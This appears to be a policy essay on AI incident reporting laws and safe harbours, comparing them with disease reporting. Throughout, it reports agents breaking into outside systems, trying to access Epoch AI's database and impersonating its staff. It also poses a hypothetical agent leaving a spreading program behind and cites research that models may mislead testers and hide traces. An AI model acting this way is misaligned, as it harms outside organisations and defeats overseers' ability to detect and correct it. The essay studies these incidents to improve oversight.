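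Whether an incident meets the definition therefore depends mostly on how much harm it causes. If an agent breaks into a company but does little damage, the developer can have nothing to report, even if the same failure would have been disastrous at a hospital. The New York and Illinois laws will set shorter deadlines, but they use essentially the same definition, so they will probably leave out most such incidents. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition.

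### The European inquiry

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation in October.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. A serious incident under the Act involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The attack arguably caused none of these. Commission guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

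The inquiry shows other developers that a vague report may not satisfy the AI Office. But because OpenAI's report led to an investigation, a company that doubts whether an incident falls under the Act may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

### Requests for immediate disclosure

The White House created a Super Intelligence Force in October to oversee advanced AI. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government.

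The next day, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity published guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than California does. Hoefer explains that the definition covers significant actions an agent takes without instructions, if they compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face would probably both qualify. The guidance also covers near misses and calls for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, which would make it harder to dispute later when they learned of an incident. However, the guidance is voluntary, and the binding state laws define incidents narrowly.

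On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his government and others had asked the major developers to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred, but he did not commit to a number of days. He said OpenAI was waiting to see whether the government would set a deadline, and that it supported reporting rules, whether set by legislation or regulation.

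Australia has gone further towards making reporting a legal duty. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a Guardian report. One recommendation was to consider requiring developers to notify the authorities of incidents within set periods. The requirement could cover model misbehaviour as well as cyber incidents involving agents, so it might include cases that California's law leaves out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator.

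The government has so far agreed only to consider mandatory reporting, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The review also suggested considering a criminal offence for developers whose models do harm because they failed to take reasonable precautions. If parliament adopts both mandatory reporting and the new offence without limiting how prosecutors can use the reports, a developer that promptly reports a breach may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself, which could make developers less willing to come forward.

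## Which lessons from disease reporting apply to AI developers

If the pig farmer Bobby Waugh had called a vet in 2001, he would have risked prosecution, as a developer does when it reports its own breach. Governments have tried several methods to get farmers, hospitals and ministries to report despite such risks, and most of these methods have some counterpart for AI.

Researchers who write about AI incidents often borrow from aviation and health care. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries, including these two and rail. It finds that a reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine for what they report will report less.

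### GovAI's seven proposals

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara proposed seven changes to the American state rules and the EU's rules in a policy brief for GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Each has a rough equivalent in disease control:

| Proposal | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Farmers must report a suspected case before a laboratory confirms it |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Reporting disease on the farm, before any animal is sold |
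| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | The BSE Inquiry, and South Korea's state audit after MERS |
| Require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions | Ear tags and movement records |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Keeping patient samples, which Hubei reportedly ordered companies to destroy |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Paying farmers only if they report promptly |
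| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Inspecting a poultry farm before it restocks |

With the first two changes, the rules would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since it began in an evaluation and fell below California's harm threshold. The third change responds to the investigations that followed. OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate, but GovAI thinks the limited scope of those investigations left important questions unanswered.

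### Safe harbour instead of compensation

Farmers receive compensation because the state destroys their animals. AI developers don't lose property this way, and few taxpayers would want to pay a company for an accident it had caused. The closest substitute for compensation is a safe harbour for developers that report incidents.

The best-known model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US aviation regulator had NASA run it because NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes the names of the people who report, and the regulator can use the reports for enforcement only in exceptional cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the system as an example for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to apply aviation's principles to the EU's AI Act by separating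 reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators.

The aviation model has failed elsewhere. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined a similar programme, also run by NASA, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may be just as reluctant, since they compete closely and dislike sharing technical details. The aviation system mainly protects individual workers, while a safe harbour for AI would mainly protect companies.

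A safe harbour can remove only the legal part of a developer's loss from reporting. Suppose a developer would lose 80 by reporting an incident and 75 by staying silent. If legal exposure makes up 3 of the 80, full protection reduces the loss from reporting to 77, and the developer still stays silent. If it makes up 30, the loss falls to 50 and the developer reports. The legal risk from the 2026 breaches seems modest so far, so a safe harbour would probably have changed little that year.

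Legislators may soon increase that risk. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for developers' other duties. Both positions reflect a worry about moral hazard, in which a company takes less care because it can escape the consequences by confessing.

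This is a good objection to blanket immunity, but a narrower rule could avoid most of the problem. It could bar regulators from using a prompt report as evidence but let them punish carelessness they can prove in other ways. Victims could still sue, and a developer that hid an incident would lose its protection. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, says the White House's Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. The effect on companies' incentives would depend on the conditions attached to those limits.

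*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests an arrangement closer to conditional compensation, in which developers would pay a deposit when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. Because the money would be the companies' own, this avoids the objection to paying them for accidents. But a developer that stayed silent would risk its deposit only if someone was likely to find out, and fines have the same weakness.

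### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Farmers must report a notifiable disease as soon as they suspect it, but California's law mostly requires AI developers to report only after serious harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the one exception, the law's category for deceptive models, is circular, because before reporting, a developer would have to establish the kinds of things a report is supposed to help people find out.

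Near misses matter because they are much more common than disasters. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and about four in five caused no harm. By another estimate, near misses in health care happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

The same ratio is the basis of the main practical objection to mandatory reporting. If it held for AI, ten harmful incidents a year could come with 3,000 near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that overly broad definitions of an incident would make the important reports hard to find. The forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants developers to share near misses voluntarily. It thinks they will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report.

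Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the worry about volume is reasonable. A rule could address it by requiring immediate reports only for serious near misses, such as an agent reaching a real company's systems, and periodic summaries of the rest. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting and would let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

A narrow definition also has a drawback, because companies learn what it excludes. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's study of American data breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

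A duty to report can also discourage developers from looking for problems, just as sanctions can discourage governments from paying for disease surveillance. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a developer must report only what its risk assessments reveal, it has a reason to do fewer assessments or do them badly. Reporting rules therefore need to be paired with requirements for a minimum amount of testing and monitoring.

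### Objections to short deadlines

The Frontier Model Forum says short deadlines can lead to "premature and unreliable reports" if regulators expect a full explanation of the cause. Arnold and Llerena add that engineers may need the first days to contain the incident. They would keep very short deadlines for the few most severe cases and allow more time for events like the Hugging Face attack.

Both objections apply mainly to the full report. A developer can report within a day that its agent appears to have entered a system, then explain weeks later why it happened. Wei and Heim suggest a phased rule like this for severe incidents, and Arnold and Llerena accept a simple first notice where a fuller one would get in the way.

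OpenAI now accepts that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A first notice will sometimes be a false alarm, but a company that checks its logs unnecessarily loses much less than a country whose exports stop because of a mistaken report.

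### What a month's wait could cost

Suppose that during a test an agent installs a program on two computers at an outside company, giving the agent continued access to them. The developer finds this in its logs, stops the agent and investigates for 28 days before telling anyone, about as long as OpenAI waited before it wrote to Services Australia. The program keeps running because it uses a small AI model stored on the two computers.

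In this example, the number of affected computers also doubles every week, and the company's staff, once warned, can clean ten at the end of each week.

| Company warned | Affected at the time | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 14 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Day 21 | 16 | 22 | 34 | 58 |
| Day 28 | 32 | 54 | 98 | 186 |

The response window closes a little over 16 days after the developer's discovery, when ten computers are affected and the program starts spreading faster than the staff can remove it. A short message on day 0 identifying the two computers would have done far more good than even an excellent report from the inquiry on day 28.

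The doubling time and the cleaning rate are invented, but the program itself is less far-fetched. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) and that this worm could change its strategy as it spread.

In published accounts of the 2026 cases, no agent kept spreading through outside systems after its developer discovered the breach. But the weakness in the Medicare portal stayed open during the month OpenAI waited, so another attacker could have used it.

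### Detection from outside

Informal surveillance of disease works because many people can see dying chickens or a crowded hospital. An AI agent's intrusion may leave traces only in the records of the developer and the victim, so journalists may have no way to notice it. Several victims in 2026 were themselves unaware of intrusions until the developer contacted them.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem because they rely heavily on the press. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied methods from disease surveillance to one such database. For 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, reports came an average of 170 days after the event, even though these incidents happened on public roads.

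Companies that test models are better placed to notice an incident, but they often work for the developers. An episode in October shows how a second witness can encourage disclosure. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator required them to. Neely thinks each was open because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but both could also improve their reputations by being candid.

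Government institutes have fewer commercial conflicts of interest than developers. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed a problem in one of its tests within days, while Anthropic took months to find its earliest breach. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. These institutes can monitor the tests they run, but usually not the far larger number that developers run privately. They would need access to developers' records to make discovery much more likely.

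Developers also cannot monitor models once they release them for anyone to download and run. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover both the company that built a model and those that deploy it. Aviation incident reports already come from many sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American regulator's records, which combine reports from at least 11 systems.

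### Who should receive the reports

Like Britain's agriculture ministry during the BSE years, AI developers have a conflict of interest. They sell models and also decide which incidents are worth reporting. Letting a government decide instead removes the developers' conflict, but governments have conflicts of interest too.

The Australian government, for example, was considering tighter rules while encouraging American AI companies to invest in the country, according to The Straits Times. Its security staff also wanted a say in what OpenAI published about the Medicare breach. In the United States, a defence official is in charge of the federal reporting process that Hoefer describes, and the official's department has an interest in obtaining advanced AI as well as in learning about its failures.

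Wei and Heim point out that regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make the regulators themselves look bad. They think a body that cannot punish anyone may win trust more easily. One example is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines. An AI equivalent could investigate incidents while a separate regulator handled penalties.

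Such a body would need the power to publish, as Britain's Food Standards Agency has. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may share from assessments of models that developers use internally. A warning that stays in a state office does little to protect a company in another state that uses the same vulnerable software.

### Protecting people who warn

The engineer who reads the logs at an AI developer is in Li Wenliang's position. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. That protection may not cover an engineer who reveals a smaller breach, such as the one in Australia, which is much the same gap as in the reporting duty.

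Wei and Heim report that people still fear reprisal when they can report anonymously. If five people worked on a test, their manager can guess which of them described it. Zaki would have had the same problem in Jeddah if he had reported anonymously. A ban on retaliation that covers any good-faith report of an incident would therefore protect reporters better than anonymity alone.

Outside testers may need protection too. According to Mint, the UK institute's staff privately express concerns about new AI systems but are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. Developers would not give the institute early access to their models without some secrecy. An exception to these agreements could let staff warn the victim of an incident, or a designated authority, without publishing anything.

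### Where AI incidents differ from outbreaks

A farmer whose chickens catch bird flu has usually done nothing wrong, but an AI developer built the agent that caused the incident and usually chose the test. This makes developers more likely to conceal incidents, because reporting one also means admitting a possible fault. Reporting rules can still work. Developers can prevent incidents more easily than most farmers can prevent disease, so the law can hold them responsible for carelessness while treating those that report honestly much more leniently than those that conceal incidents.

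AI developers can also conceal incidents more easily than farmers can when the evidence is in their own logs. A farmer has to hide carcasses from neighbours, while a developer can delete a file or never open it. But logs can preserve evidence of an incident far better than carcasses can, provided the law requires developers to keep the logs and lets auditors read them. Suppose an auditor reads a random 5 percent of test runs and recognises every sign of trouble. The auditor has a 5 percent chance of catching an incident confined to one run, but a 64 percent chance of catching one that left traces in 20 runs (1 − 0.95²⁰).

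Publishing details of an AI incident can help attackers, whereas publishing the genome of the COVID-19 virus could not infect anyone. This risk probably makes concealment more likely because it gives developers a respectable reason to say nothing. That reason applies to public disclosure but hardly to a private warning to the company with the weakness. A developer could immediately warn the victim and a regulator, then publish the technical details after the weakness is fixed or by a set date.

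Epidemiologists can often estimate how fast a disease spreads, but there is no known growth rate for AI incidents that would show how quickly developers must respond. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or use may have doubled. Self-driving cars are an exception because California records the miles they drive, so incidents can be compared with use. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI capabilities change quickly, so even a measured rate could soon be out of date.

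This uncertainty is a poor argument for waiting, although it makes delay easier to excuse because nobody can show how much harm another week of silence will do. The 2005 health regulations require governments to report unusual events before anyone knows how fast they will spread, and a legal deadline for AI incidents could work the same way.

A model may also hide traces of what it has done. Matias and Zhang write that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for certain results, can encourage it to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Such behaviour mainly delays detection. It gives the developer no new reason to conceal what it knows, though a developer could use it as an excuse for not having known. Logs that the model cannot alter would help with both the delay and the excuse.

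Finally, a developer can often stop its system at once, and loses far less by doing so than a farmer who loses a herd. This should make concealment less likely, because reporting an incident need not mean destroying anything valuable. But an easy remedy also lets the developer fix the problem quietly and decide that nobody else needs to know, much as Google did when its model had stopped by itself. Stopping the agent also does not fix the weakness it found, remove software it left behind or recall a model that other people have downloaded, so the affected company still needs a warning.
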